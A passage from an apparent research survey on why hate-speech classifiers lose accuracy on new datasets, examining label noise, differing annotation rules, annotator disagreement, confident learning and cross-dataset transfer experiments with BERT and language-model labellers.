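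Language models can also confuse criticism of a policy with hostility to people. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann et al., 2026) collected comments from the TikTok accounts of six German parties to find hostility towards immigrants without flagging criticism of immigration policy. In a pilot with one broad question, human annotators had a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.175. The team then asked two questions instead, first whether a comment was about immigrants or immigration and then whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. Agreement on the final label reached an alpha of 0.43 in the main round, which had three annotators per comment. Annotators agreed more on a comment's topic than on whether it was hostile.

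GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, labelled 21.8% of 25,974 comments on immigration as hostile when the team asked it the two questions, and 30.2% when they asked it one broad question. Qwen3.5, an open model, labelled about 31% as hostile even with the two questions. The team found that every version except GPT-5.2 with two questions flagged too many comments about border control and economic competition. A classifier trained on those labels would learn to treat a policy position as a sign of hate.

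### From a label to a lower score elsewhere

Partisan labels can cause a transfer gap only if the source dataset's annotators labelled attacks on parties as hate, and the classifier learned from those labels to treat party names, politicians' names or political insults as signs of hate. The classifier must then flag comments in the new dataset for containing these terms, and that dataset's annotators must have labelled the same comments as harmless.

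It is well documented that several datasets count political hostility as hate by design, and that others do so after their classes are merged. The label-noise explanation depends on annotators labelling it as hate against their guidelines, and how often that happens is much less clear.

There is less evidence for the second step. Wich and colleagues traced it in the Merkel tweet, and Grimminger and Klinger's list of typical hateful words also suggests it. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026), a study of political news, describes a related risk. Language models asked for labels without examples overstated how strongly an article's tone towards a topic was associated with its perceived ideology. According to the study, a classifier trained on such labels will fail on articles where tone and ideology don't match.

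The evidence for the third step is mostly limited to false alarms within a single dataset. BERT's precision on affiliation-directed abuse in the Contextual Abuse Dataset was 0.37, so nearly two in three entries it put in this class did not belong there. Vidgen and colleagues report that many of its mistakes involved neutral entries with swearing, aggressive language or the names of identity groups, but they do not say how many involved political parties.

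Grimminger and Klinger tested transfer by training BERT separately on their election tweets, Davidson's dataset and HASOC, and testing each version on all three. The results that involve Davidson look wrong. The classifier trained on election tweets flagged 16% of Davidson's hateful or offensive tweets and 75% of the harmless ones, and all four transfers to or from Davidson were similarly worse than guessing. Accidentally swapping the two labels in one dataset would produce this pattern. If that happened, the election classifier really flagged 84% of the hateful or offensive tweets and 25% of the harmless ones, which would be unremarkable.

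The transfers between HASOC and the election tweets look sound. BERT trained on HASOC found 53% of the hateful election tweets, about the same as BERT trained on the election tweets themselves (54%). But it also flagged 23% of the harmless ones, compared with 6%, and its F1 on hateful tweets was 0.29 instead of 0.53. Political opinion is a protected characteristic in HASOC, so a tendency to flag political hostility could explain the false alarms. HASOC's different topics, its inconsistent English labels or the lower rate of hate in the election tweets could also explain them, and the experiment cannot separate these causes.

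No study has isolated how much partisan labels lower a classifier's score on a new dataset, but we can roughly estimate how large the drop could be if the labelling rules were the only difference. The Contextual Abuse Dataset has 2,712 identity labels and 688 comments that attack political groups. Suppose one team counted both as hate, another counted only the first, and no comment belonged to both groups. A perfect classifier for the first team would have a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 1 on the second team's labels, for an F1 of 0.89. That is a drop of 0.11, compared with 0.33 in the earlier example, where attacks on parties were as common as attacks on ethnic and religious groups. With the proportions in the Ethiopian tweets, the drop could reach about 0.36, though it would be smaller if many of the political tweets also attack an ethnic group.

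A direct test would take fairly little work because the Contextual Abuse Dataset already marks comments with political targets. A team could train one classifier with those comments labelled as hate and another with them labelled as harmless, then test both on a dataset where only attacks on identity groups are labelled as hate. The training comments would be identical, so any difference in the scores would come from the labels. Yoder and colleagues did something similar for hate against men and white people, but removed the comments instead of relabelling them.

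The target dataset would also need enough harmless political comments to reveal false alarms, and most research datasets have few. Vidgen et al. (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, show one way to find such comments. They sorted tweets directed at British members of parliament during the 2017 election into 20 bands by classifier score, then had people label 50 tweets from each band. They did this once for a classifier trained on Davidson's data and once for Google's Perspective. This sampling produces political tweets across the full range of scores, including many that a classifier trained on partisan labels might wrongly flag.

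## Reading the data by hand to find why labels disagree

Someone has to read the comments that two datasets label differently to tell whether the cause is wrong labels, different labeling rules, or different opinions. An audit of one dataset checks its labels against its own rules, while a comparison of two datasets applies both teams' rules to the same comments.

Suppose dataset A's annotators labelled a comment as hate, and dataset B's annotators labelled the same or a very similar comment as harmless. An inspector gives the comment to two new groups of annotators, one using A's guidelines and the other using B's. The table lists the likely cause of the disagreement for each result.

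| What the new annotators choose | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| hate under A's rules, harmless under B's | the rules differ |
| the same label under both sets of rules | one of the original labels is wrong |
| "can't judge without the thread or the author" | missing context |
| split votes under both sets of rules, with each person standing by their answer | opinion |

The second row is uncertain. If the new annotators find the comment harmless under both sets of rules, A's label may be a slip, but A's annotators may also have had a different opinion from the new ones. Reading the comments by hand can show which causes are present and, if the sample is random, how common each one is. Measuring how much each cause lowers a classifier's score takes a training experiment.

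### A procedure for two datasets

The inspector needs a random sample from each dataset to estimate how often the labels break that dataset's rules. If annotators reject 5 of 100 randomly chosen labels, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 11%. If they reject 20 of 400, the interval runs from about 3% to 8%.

The inspector should also sample the transferred classifier's errors, which contain many more conflicts to study. That sample alone would overstate the label error rate, so the rates for labels the classifier contradicts and labels it matches should be weighted by their shares of the dataset. For example, if a classifier contradicts 20% of the labels, and annotators reject 30% of those but only 3% of the rest, the overall label error rate is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.03, or 8.4%.

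Comments that appear in both datasets are the best evidence, because the text is identical and only the labels can differ. But exact matches with conflicting labels are rare. Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, merged 36 English datasets containing about 675,000 examples. They temporarily reduced every label to harmful or harmless, which hid any conflict between "hate" and "offensive", and found only 75 examples shared between datasets with conflicting labels. They didn't report how many shared examples had matching labels, so we can't calculate a conflict rate. They kept the harmful label in all 75 cases, which doesn't explain why the labels differed.

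The inspector should therefore also look for near-duplicates, such as retweets, copied slogans, and comments that differ only in a user name or link. Antypas and Camacho-Collados deleted near-duplicates when they merged datasets, because several teams had searched Twitter for similar keywords. That makes sense for training a classifier, but it removes the comments most useful to an inspector.

Next, the inspector mixes the comments from both datasets and hides the original labels, the classifier's predictions and the dataset names. A separate group of annotators should apply each set of guidelines, so that nobody carries one team's rules over to the other's. Three annotators per comment are too few to rule out a misreading. Annotators should be able to answer "unsure" or "not enough context", and should name the rule they applied for each label.

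Finally, two people independently classify each conflict as an error, a rule difference, missing context or a difference of opinion, and report how well they agree. They should also report the annotators' agreement under each set of guidelines and the share of conflicts in each category, with confidence intervals for the shares. Agreement will probably be modest. When Xiao and colleagues relabelled data for three tasks, their agreement was lowest on hate speech, below the alphas of 0.71 for sentiment and 0.68 for stance.

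### Six comments from five datasets

In *Label modification and bootstrapping for zero-shot cross-lingual hate speech detection*, Bigoulaeva, Hangya and colleagues (2023) listed three pairs of comments to show how labels can conflict between datasets. They did not relabel the comments, so the causes suggested below are only probable.

| Comment, paraphrased | Dataset | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a sexist insult for Hillary Clinton and accuses her of lying and keeping Harvey Weinstein's money | HatEval | hateful |
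| Uses a sexist insult for Angela Merkel and asks how she got the idea of changing the country so much, with hashtags against her and against refugees | Ross and colleagues | not hate |
| Uses a sexist insult for another user | Davidson | hate |
| Mocks another user for starting a thread and adds a homophobic slur | Stormfront | not hate |
| Accuses the German media of half-truths and compares them to state propaganda | GermEval 2018 | abuse |
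| Claims that Jews run the media and brainwash people | Stormfront | hate |

The labels for the Clinton and Merkel examples most likely disagree because the two datasets follow different rules. HatEval covers hate against women and immigrants, while Ross and colleagues looked for hate against refugees and Muslims, so a sexist insult to Merkel falls outside their subject.

To confirm this, an inspector would have people label the Merkel tweet under HatEval's rules and check whether those rules count a sexist insult to one politician as hatred of women. If they don't, the Clinton label is an error, and HatEval's annotators treated partisan criticism as hate. The hashtag against refugees complicates the Merkel label because it falls within the subject of that dataset. But the team found its tweets by searching for such hashtags, so a hashtag alone can't have been enough for a "hate" label. The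 two annotators' separate votes would show whether they disagreed about the tweet.

The Stormfront dataset's "not hate" label for an insult to one person follows its rules, which define hate as a deliberate attack on a group because of its identity. Bigoulaeva and colleagues explain a similar Stormfront label by saying that the insult did not address a group. The Davidson dataset's "hate" label is harder to defend, since that team's instructions said that an offensive word was not enough to make a tweet hate speech. The label is probably an error, but an inspector should check how many workers voted for "hate" and what the tweet was replying to.

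The two comments are also a poor match, because one contains a sexist insult and the other a homophobic slur. People could reasonably disagree about whether aiming a group slur at one person attacks the whole group.

Context also matters for the Stormfront comment. *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum* (2018) describes a dataset labeled by sentence rather than by post. Its annotators had a separate label for sentences that were hateful only in combination with others, which they used 168 times.

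**Attacks on the media.** GermEval's "abuse" label and Stormfront's "hate" label don't conflict here. GermEval's "abuse" means treating someone as a representative of a group and ascribing fixed bad qualities to the whole group, and Bigoulaeva and colleagues treated it as equivalent to Stormfront's "hate". One comment attacks news organisations and the other attacks Jews. To find a real conflict, an inspector would need a Stormfront comment that attacks the media without mentioning Jews.

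Bigoulaeva and colleagues chose these pairs as illustrations, and the comments in each pair are different texts on the same topic. The pairs show that such cases exist, but not how common they are.

### The same comments under five definitions

Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Harmful Language Datasets*, tested how much the definition matters by relabelling 1,000 comments, taken in equal numbers from four existing sets. Two were the hate-speech and offensive-language sets from Davidson's tweets. The others were TRAC-1's Facebook comments, which were labelled for aggression, and Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments.

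Crowd workers in the United States labelled the comments using one of five definitions: toxic, abusive, offensive, hate speech, or "HOTA", a category the team invented to cover all four. The instructions differed only in the term and its definition, and gave the same examples each time. The team repeated each experiment five times with different comments.

Agreement was low and varied between rounds. It was most consistent for toxicity and HOTA, but even there alpha stayed below 0.5. Using a dataset's own definition didn't help. Workers agreed more consistently on Davidson's hate-speech tweets when they judged toxicity than when they used Davidson's definition of hate speech.

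The team then trained BERT on other comments from each source, using the original labels, and tested it on the 1,000 comments against both the original and the new labels. The table shows the accuracy of the classifier trained on Davidson's offensive-language set.

| Test labels | Davidson, offensive-language set | TRAC-1 | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| Toxic | 0.72 | 0.83 | −0.11 |
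| Hate speech | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| Offensive | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Abusive | 0.61 | 0.62 | −0.01 |
| HOTA | 0.76 | 0.84 | −0.08 |

The classifier had the usual transfer gap when scored against the original labels, doing better on data from its own source than on other datasets. When the same classifier was scored against the new labels, the gap shrank or reversed, which surprised Korre and colleagues. Across four training sources and five definitions, accuracy on the classifier's own source was lower with the new labels in 18 of 20 cases. Even when the new labels followed Davidson's own definition of hate speech, the accuracy of the classifier trained on Davidson's dataset fell from 0.82 to 0.64 on that dataset.

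One explanation is that each classifier scored higher on its own source because it had learned the original annotators' habits, which the new workers didn't share. Noisy new labels could also explain the drops, but not the 0.20 rise on TRAC-1. That rise is too large to be chance, although each score is based on at most 250 comments and is uncertain by about 0.05 or more.

A change in the balance of labels might explain the rise. Half of the original labels in each source were positive, but the new workers may have given most TRAC-1 comments the same label. A classifier that usually predicted that label would then score well without being any better at telling harmful comments from harmless ones. Korre and colleagues reported accuracy but not F1, and didn't say how many comments the workers labelled as harmful, so we can't check this.

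### New labels compared with the old ones

Arhin, Baldini and colleagues (2021), in *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?*, relabelled 100 random comments from each of three datasets: HateXplain, Jigsaw's collection of 1.8 million comments, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), which has 45,318 posts labelled for offensiveness. All five researchers labelled the HateXplain and Jigsaw comments, and three labelled the SBIC posts.

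Annotators labelled each comment in three ways. Under the strict reading, any offensive word made the whole comment offensive. Under the relaxed reading, they used their own judgement, and a comment could be offensive without containing any particular word. For the third label, they asked whether the comment would still be offensive if a member of the group it mentioned had written it. The table shows how often the majority label matched the original label, with kappa calculated from the published label counts. It leaves out the third label, which gave nearly the same results as the relaxed reading.

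| Dataset | Strict: match | Strict: kappa | Relaxed: match | Relaxed: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 77% | 0.50 | 80% | 0.58 |
| Jigsaw | 91% | 0.27 | 92% | 0.46 |
| SBIC | 54% | 0.21 | 86% | 0.73 |

Changing the rule raised the match on SBIC from 54% to 86%, even though the same three people labelled the same posts. Many SBIC posts are offensive by implication, such as jokes that demean women without using a rude word, and people applying the strict reading tend to miss these. Jigsaw seems to have the most reliable labels, but 91 of its 100 comments were originally labelled harmless, so calling every comment harmless would also have matched 91% of the labels. With only 100 comments per dataset, the true match rate for HateXplain, measured at 80%, could be anywhere from about 71% to 87%.

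The team also found comments that nobody could judge properly without context. One HateXplain post is just four words about why Arabs lose wars, and the post could be a taunt or the title of a history lecture.

In *Explain the Flag*, Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026) compared old and new labels for 1,600 tweets. The English and French tweets came from large merged collections of hate-speech data, and the Greek ones came from OffensEval 2020, a research contest on offensive language. The 18 annotators belonged to or worked with organisations concerned with hate speech and online safety. Each tweet was judged by three of them under the United Nations definition of hate speech, which the team applied to a list of characteristics including political affiliation and occupation.

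| Language | Tweets | Majority label matched original | Unanimous label matched original | Agreement among new annotators (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 600 | 66% | 71% | 0.54 |
| French | 400 | 57% | 58% | 0.74 |
| Greek | 600 | 72% | 76% | 0.65 |

The French result is the most informative. The new annotators agreed with each other more than in the other languages, yet their labels matched the original ones only slightly more often than random labels would have. Even when all three agreed, they contradicted the original label 42% of the time. Random mistakes or differing opinions among the new annotators would also have lowered their agreement with each other, so the mismatch probably comes from a different definition of hate speech or from systematic errors in the original labels.

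The direction of the mismatch helps identify the cause. The Greek labels cover offensive language in general, so they include many tweets that the UN definition of hate speech leaves out. This disagreement comes from different labelling rules. In the English data, many tweets originally labelled as harmless clearly demeaned people for their identity. Liartis and colleagues wrote that annotation errors or different interpretations of hate speech could explain this, but they did not separate the cases by cause. Their account of the French data is inconsistent. They say in one place that the original labels follow a narrower definition than theirs, and in another that the data includes a lot of aggressive language that isn't hate speech.

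The team also chose the tweets to cover many target groups and include about as many hateful as harmless ones, so the mismatch rates don't apply to the full collections.

### Asking the same person twice

Gordon et al. and Bazaid and Zubiaga used repeated labels from the same person to separate slips from opinions. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) did the same with 96 of the Fox News comments, half of them translated into German. The annotators were native German speakers fluent in English, and they received a short definition of hateful language with two examples. They labelled the same comments again two to eight weeks later, with half of the comments switched to the other language. The results cover the 22 people who passed every attention check.

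When annotators labeled the same comment twice, they chose the same label only 74.5% of the time (kappa 0.49). Two different annotators agreed 64.2% of the time. Annotators therefore disagreed with their own earlier labels about 70% as often as with someone else's (25.5% against 35.8%). Switching language wasn't the cause, because they were slightly more consistent when the language changed (76.9%) than when it stayed the same (72.3%).

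Individual consistency ranged from 20% to 91.6%. Random answers would match about half the time, so the person at 20% may have mixed up the two options in one of the rounds. Without that person, the average would be about 77%. The majority label of all 22 people was more consistent, matching the earlier majority on 88.4% of comments.

Annotators were more consistent with themselves in other studies, including Bazaid and Zubiaga's, which gave them detailed guidelines. In a second exercise on the SBIC posts, with at least a week between rounds, Arhin and colleagues matched their own earlier labels 86% to 91% of the time on average, depending on the labelling scheme. Abercrombie and colleagues cite a study in which closely supervised experts reached a kappa of 0.89 when they relabelled abusive language. Slips may therefore explain much of the disagreement when untrained people work from a short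 definition, and less when annotators are trained or have detailed rules.

The same method can sort both annotators and comments. If each annotator gives a comment the same label twice but the annotators disagree with one another, the right label is probably a matter of opinion. If they also change their own labels, the comment is probably ambiguous or hard to understand. Asking annotators to name the rule they applied would also reveal some who misread the rule the same way both times.

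### Letting a classifier find suspicious labels

Nobody can re-read every comment in a large dataset, so researchers also use software to find labels that look wrong. A common method is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang published in 2021. It uses a classifier that has not trained on a given comment to estimate the probability that the comment carries a "hate" label, much as Awal and colleagues did.

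The method then averages the estimates for each label. Suppose the average is 0.70 for comments labelled as hate and 0.20 for comments labelled as harmless. The method flags a comment labelled as harmless as suspicious if its estimate is 0.70 or higher, and a comment labelled as hate if its estimate is 0.20 or lower. Researchers often delete the flagged comments before training a new classifier.

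In *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning*, Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2023) created 10,000 artificial data points in two groups, with 30% of the points in the smaller group. The two groups needed different rules to separate positive from negative cases. In the smaller group, 40% of the positive cases were wrongly labeled negative, and 5% of the negative cases were wrongly labeled positive.

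A single classifier for both groups mostly learned the larger group's rule. Confident learning then deleted many of the smaller group's correct positive labels, and left that group with a higher share of mislabelled positive cases than random deletion would have. Li and colleagues fixed this by training a classifier and calculating averages separately for each group.

They also tried both versions on comments about young adults and about seniors from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. They compared people's answers to a single question about whether a comment was hate speech with a more careful score that combined answers to eight questions. The version with separate classifiers found more of the labels that disagreed with the score, and its flags were about as accurate as the other version's.

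This correction doesn't protect sincere minority views, because the groups are the people the comments target, not the annotators. Suppose one annotator in five considers a reclaimed slur harmless and labels it that way every time. The classifier learns that comments with the slur usually carry a "hate" label, so it treats that annotator's labels as errors. Plank called such disagreement human label variation, but in the data it looks like mistakes.

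Such deletions could affect some groups of annotators more than others. Arhin and colleagues found that white annotators supplied 80% of the labels in SBIC. Black annotators disagreed with the final label 17.4% of the time, compared with 12.2% for white annotators, so deleting every dissenting label would remove a larger share of Black annotators' labels.

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) found in *When the Majority is Wrong* that information about annotators, such as their demographics and their opinions about online content, helps predict their ratings. Purely accidental errors would not depend on an annotator's background or opinions.

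Confident learning can also miss errors that many labels share. One annotator helped label 5,730 of HateXplain's posts, about 28% of the dataset. If that person often misapplied a rule, a classifier could learn the mistake and fail to flag the affected labels.

Software that flags possible labelling errors is safer for choosing which comments to re-read than for deleting data. An inspector could send the flagged comments back to the people who labelled them, mixed with unflagged ones so that the annotators don't know which are which. If an annotator now chooses a different label, the first one was probably a slip. If the annotator gives the same label and can name a rule that supports it, the flag reflects a difference of opinion or a gap in the guidelines.

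## Whether better labels improve performance on new datasets

If wrong labels were the main reason that classifiers do badly on new datasets, training on cleaner labels should shrink the transfer gap. Researchers can test this by changing the labels while keeping the test comments the same. Few experiments do only that. Most also change the topic, the amount of training data or the test set, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the labels from the effects of those other changes.

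### Training on tweets that everyone agreed about

Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) came closest to testing this in *Agreeing to Disagree*. They built a dataset of 10,753 offensive and harmless tweets on three topics. All five crowd workers agreed on 43% of the tweets, four on 29%, and only three on 28%. Sandri and colleagues later sorted the disagreements by cause.

The team trained a separate version of BERT on 900 tweets from each level of agreement, balanced by topic and label, and tested every version on the same tweets. They then repeated the experiment with one topic left out of the training data, to test BERT on a topic it had not seen. These training sets were a third smaller.

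| Training tweets | F1, all topics in training | F1, test topic left out |
|---|---|---|
| 900 unanimous | 0.746 | 0.719 |
| 900 split 4–1 | 0.734 | 0.677 |
| 900 split 3–2 | 0.639 | 0.567 |
| 1,800 unanimous or 4–1 | 0.755 | 0.732 |
| All 2,700 | 0.745 | 0.722 |

Contested labels are worse to train on. BERT did much worse when trained only on tweets whose annotators split 3–2, and its F1 also fell more on an unseen topic, by 0.072 compared with 0.027 for unanimous tweets. But real datasets mix contested and clear comments, and there the contested ones did little harm. Removing all the 3–2 tweets from the full set raised F1 by only 0.01, on both familiar and unfamiliar topics. Leaving the test topic out of training lowered F1 by 0.023 both before and after the removal.

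Leonardelli and colleagues also replaced the labels of tweets on which annotators split 3–2 with coin flips. A coin flip differs from the majority label about half the time, so this changed roughly a sixth of the labels in the full set. F1 fell from 0.745 to 0.719. For BERT trained only on the 3–2 tweets, it fell from 0.639 to 0.505, so the original labels did carry information.

The left-out topics don't amount to a new dataset, since one team collected and labelled everything in the same way. The experiment tests transfer between teams only once, with a BERT model trained on Founta's dataset. That model scored 0.667 on the test tweets, about 0.08 below BERT trained on the team's own 2,700 tweets. It would probably have scored higher on a random sample, because the team deliberately included many tweets on which classifiers trained on Founta disagreed. Before hiring annotators, the team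 had trained five classifiers on Founta's tweets and let them vote on 400,000 new tweets. All five agreed on 92% of the tweets, but the team picked equal numbers with unanimous, 4–1 and 3–2 votes, so the classifiers had disagreed on about two thirds of the tweets it picked.

Founta's labels were still useful. BERT trained first on Founta and then on 600 unanimously labelled tweets scored 0.747 on an unseen topic, compared with 0.719 when trained on the 600 tweets alone.

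### Contested comments in the test set

Annotator agreement mattered far more in the test set than in the training set. BERT trained on the 1,800 clearer tweets scored 0.860 on unanimous test tweets, 0.768 on 4–1 tweets and 0.574 on 3–2 tweets. BERT trained on 3–2 tweets did no better on 3–2 test tweets, scoring 0.567.

The share of contested comments can therefore make one dataset look harder than another. Leonardelli and colleagues had five workers relabel 1,173 tweets from the test set of OffensEval 2020. The new majority contradicted the official label on only 75 tweets (6.4%), half of them 3–2 splits. The team then scored 81 of the contest entries separately on the tweets at each level of agreement.

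| Level of agreement | OffensEval tweets | Average F1 of contest systems |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 887 (76%) | 0.915 |
| Split 4–1 | 173 (15%) | 0.817 |
| Split 3–2 | 113 (10%) | 0.656 |

Weighted by these shares, the average is about 0.88, compared with about 0.80 if the three levels were equally common. Both figures are rough because F1 scores don't average exactly. A classifier could lose around eight points by moving from a dataset of mostly clear comments to one full of borderline cases, even if the rules, topic and quality of the annotators stayed the same. The labels would then contribute to the transfer gap, but a classifier trained on the harder dataset would lose the same points.

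*The Reliability Fallacy*, a 2025 preprint, shows how easily this effect can be mistaken for an improvement in training. It compares two versions of HateXplain, both with hateful and offensive posts merged into one "toxic" class. One version has all 20,148 posts with their majority labels, and the other has only the 13,761 posts on which all three annotators agreed. For ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, weighted F1 rose from 0.745 on the first version to 0.813 on the second. The preprint concludes that contested labels hold classifiers back more than model design does.

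But the two scores come from different tests. Each version of the dataset was split separately into training and test posts, so the second classifier was tested only on posts whose annotators agreed. Such posts are easier to classify regardless of the training data. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, which used three classes instead of two, BERT was 11 points more accurate on unanimous HateXplain posts than on all HateXplain posts, with no change in training. That difference is larger than the seven points *The Reliability Fallacy* attributes to clean labels.

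In the preprint, cutting the majority-label version down to 13,761 posts did not change its scores, so the size of the training set isn't the explanation. But the preprint didn't test both classifiers on the same posts to control for differences in the test data. Both versions also come from HateXplain, so the comparison can't show whether clean labels help on another dataset.

### Datasets with the same rules

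If classifiers still perform worse on a new dataset annotated under the same guidelines, that would count against the view that differences in guidelines cause the drop. Seemann, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Generalizability of Abusive Language Detection Models on Homogeneous German Datasets*, using data from three GermEval contests and the German part of HASOC. The 2018 and 2019 GermEval contests share their guidelines, while the 2021 contest has slightly different ones and uses Facebook comments. They tested BERT, a small neural network and the three word-counting classifiers from their other GermEval study. The table shows macro-F1 averaged over the five classifiers.

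| Test set | Trained on its own training set | Trained on 2018 | Trained on 2018 and 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GermEval 2018 | 64.8 | 64.8 | 67.9 |
| GermEval 2019 | 63.6 | 62.6 | 66.6 |
| GermEval 2021 | 57.1 | 55.3 | 52.6 |
| HASOC, German | 49.2 | 55.4 | 56.6 |

The gap nearly disappeared between the two contests that shared labelling rules. Classifiers trained on 2018 data lost 2.2 points on the 2019 test set and scored only one point below classifiers trained on 2019 data. The 2018 abuse came mainly from the far right, while the 2019 organisers added antisemitic and far-left material. But part of the 2019 data came from the 2018 collection, a weakness the earlier study shared.

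On the 2021 comments, the same classifiers scored 9.5 points lower than on their own test set. Most of that drop comes from the 2021 comments being harder to classify, since even classifiers trained on 2021 data scored less than two points higher on them. The 2019 tweets were labeled under the same rules as the original training data. Adding them to the training data raised scores by about three points on both Twitter contests, which used those rules, but lowered scores on the Facebook comments, which did not.

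Classifiers trained on a dataset usually do better on it than classifiers trained on other data, but a poor training set can reverse this. Only 12% of HASOC's German training posts are abusive, and the neural classifiers trained on them detected almost no abuse. Classifiers trained on GermEval did better on HASOC than those trained on HASOC itself.

Seemann and colleagues also read 600 comments that classifiers trained on several contests misclassified but classifiers trained on the test contest got right. In the 2018 and 2019 tweets, the missed abuse often contained words that were rare in the training data, which suggests that differences in the text contributed to the errors. The German verb for "to hate", for instance, occurred only six times. They also found some labels that broke the guidelines, but didn't report how many.

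For 2021, they report that many comments labelled toxic looked harmless, which they attribute to the missing context. This finding is doubtful because the paper lists 460 toxic comments that the combined classifier missed, but if about 35% of the 944 test comments are toxic, as in the whole dataset, there are only about 330 to miss. Accidentally swapping the two labels would explain both the impossible count and why the "toxic" comments looked harmless.

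### Pooling many datasets

A team can also try to average out each dataset's peculiarities by training on many datasets together. Antypas and Camacho-Collados merged the tweets from 13 datasets and tested several models on the test sets of 12 of them. They compared training on the full pool with training on the best single dataset and on a mixed sample from the pool the same size as that dataset. The table shows the average macro-F1.

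| Model | Full pool | Same-size mixture | Best single dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 67.9 | 61.4 | 57.2 |
| RoBERTa | 69.7 | 62.8 | 60.1 |
| BERTweet | 70.1 | 68.6 | 58.3 |
| TimeLMs | 70.7 | 64.0 | 61.0 |

The mixture beat the best single dataset for all four models, so variety helps even without more data. But the pool contains training tweets from every dataset in the test, so this result shows that one model can learn many datasets at once but doesn't show how well it would do on a new one.

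One test set also inflates the gains. In a collection about prejudice against East Asians, 746 of the 767 test tweets count as hateful. BERT scored 19.8 there when trained on one other dataset and 49.3 when trained on the pooled data, but a model that flagged every tweet would have scored 49.

Pooling lowered performance where a dataset's rules were unusual. On Grimminger and Klinger's election tweets, BERT scored 73.5 when trained only on those tweets and 60.5 when trained on the full pool. Most of the other datasets have no rule like theirs on mocking nicknames for candidates, so a classifier trained on the pool has to fit conflicting labels. The low share of hateful tweets in the election data, about one in eight, could also explain part of the drop.

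Antypas and Camacho-Collados tested the pooled models on new data by collecting tweets from International Women's Day and a day against homophobia. For BERT, training on the full pool did no better than training on the best single dataset, and for the other three models it did only 2 to 4 points better. The same-size mixtures did 7 to 22 points better than the full pool, perhaps because they contained equal numbers of hateful and harmless tweets. These results are fragile because one person labelled the test set and only 20 of its 171 tweets are hateful.

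Shubeli and colleagues trained BERT on two pooled datasets from Davidson, HatEval and HateXplain and tested it on the third. The average AUC was 0.731, compared with 0.672 for BERT trained on one dataset. When they cut the pool to the size of the larger of its two datasets, the average was still 0.725. The gain of about six points on new data therefore came mostly from variety, even though each added dataset brought its own errors and labeling rules.

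### Telling a language model what each dataset wants

Edman and colleagues pooled datasets on a larger scale. They converted their 36 merged datasets into questions and answers and used them to train a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 language model. Each question names the category that the dataset uses, such as "hateful" or "offensive", so the model can learn a different boundary for each category, much as Yuan and Rizoiu's system did with separate heads.

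For each of nine test datasets, they also trained a version without that dataset's training labels. The table shows macro-F1 for the five datasets whose main task is a yes-or-no question about abuse.

| Test dataset | No training on hate-speech data | Trained on the other datasets | Trained on all 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI 2018 (misogyny) | 59.8 | 78.4 | 81.0 |
| EDOS (sexism) | 66.7 | 76.0 | 83.7 |
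| HASOC | 71.5 | 70.3 | 76.7 |
| HatEval | 58.1 | 52.5 | 56.8 |
| OffensEval 2020 | 80.8 | 88.8 | 92.8 |
| Average | 67.4 | 73.2 | 78.2 |

Training on the target dataset's own labels raised scores by five points on average. That gain includes the effect of everything specific to the dataset that a model can learn from its training examples, such as its labelling rules, topics and annotators' habits. HatEval was an exception, because the model did badly on its official test set even after training on HatEval itself. Atapattu and colleagues had found that HatEval's training and test sets label tweets with the same hashtag as hateful at very different rates.

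Over all 17 tasks in the study, the difference was much larger, with an average score of 56.4 without the target dataset's labels and 70.3 with them. Most of this difference comes from tasks that require finer distinctions. On HatEval's second task, which includes deciding whether a tweet attacks an individual, the score was 29.3 without HatEval's labels and 80.0 with them. HatEval counts only attacks on individuals as targeted, while HASOC and others also count attacks on groups, so a model that has learned the usual rule will contradict HatEval's labels even when the annotators made no mistakes. This difference in definition explains only part of the loss, because the score also covers a second question that has no close counterpart in the other datasets.

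Despite some contradictory labels, the model trained on all 36 datasets averaged 70.3, compared with 68.0 for models trained on each target's data alone, and it did better on 14 of the 17 tasks. Only 75 texts appeared in two datasets with opposite labels, too few to matter in a collection of 650,000. Near-matches with conflicting labels are probably more common, but Edman and colleagues point out that they are much harder to find.

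Scores on HateXplain seem to have a ceiling. The pooled model scored 69.5 on its three classes, a version eight times as large scored 70.8, and the best earlier BERT system scored 69.9. Noisy or contested labels would produce such a limit, and annotators disagreed on about half of HateXplain's posts. But the limit applies to every classifier, including those trained and tested only on HateXplain.

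### Labels that a language model can predict

In the most informative experiment, Shubeli and colleagues asked the eight-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-3 whether each target comment was hate speech. They worded the question in ten ways and averaged the answers. They did not train the model on any of the three datasets, so its correct answers did not depend on the source team's annotators.

They also continued training the source-trained BERT on LLaMA's labels for the target comments on which LLaMA was at least 85% confident. They then replaced some of those labels with up to 2,000 from the target's own annotators. The table shows the AUC on the target, with the best result among several ways of choosing the 2,000 comments.

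| Source → target | BERT trained on source | LLaMA | BERT taught by LLaMA | Plus 2,000 target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson → HatEval | 0.704 | 0.799 | 0.771 | 0.871 |
| HateXplain → HatEval | 0.655 | 0.799 | 0.767 | 0.865 |
| HatEval → Davidson | 0.703 | 0.945 | 0.967 | 0.972 |
| HateXplain → Davidson | 0.612 | 0.945 | 0.966 | 0.971 |
| Davidson → HateXplain | 0.690 | 0.877 | 0.849 | 0.903 |
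| HatEval → HateXplain | 0.669 | 0.877 | 0.844 | 0.899 |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.874 | 0.861 | 0.914 |

The last column is slightly too high, because the team picked the best method for each row after seeing the test results. The best single method averaged 0.906.

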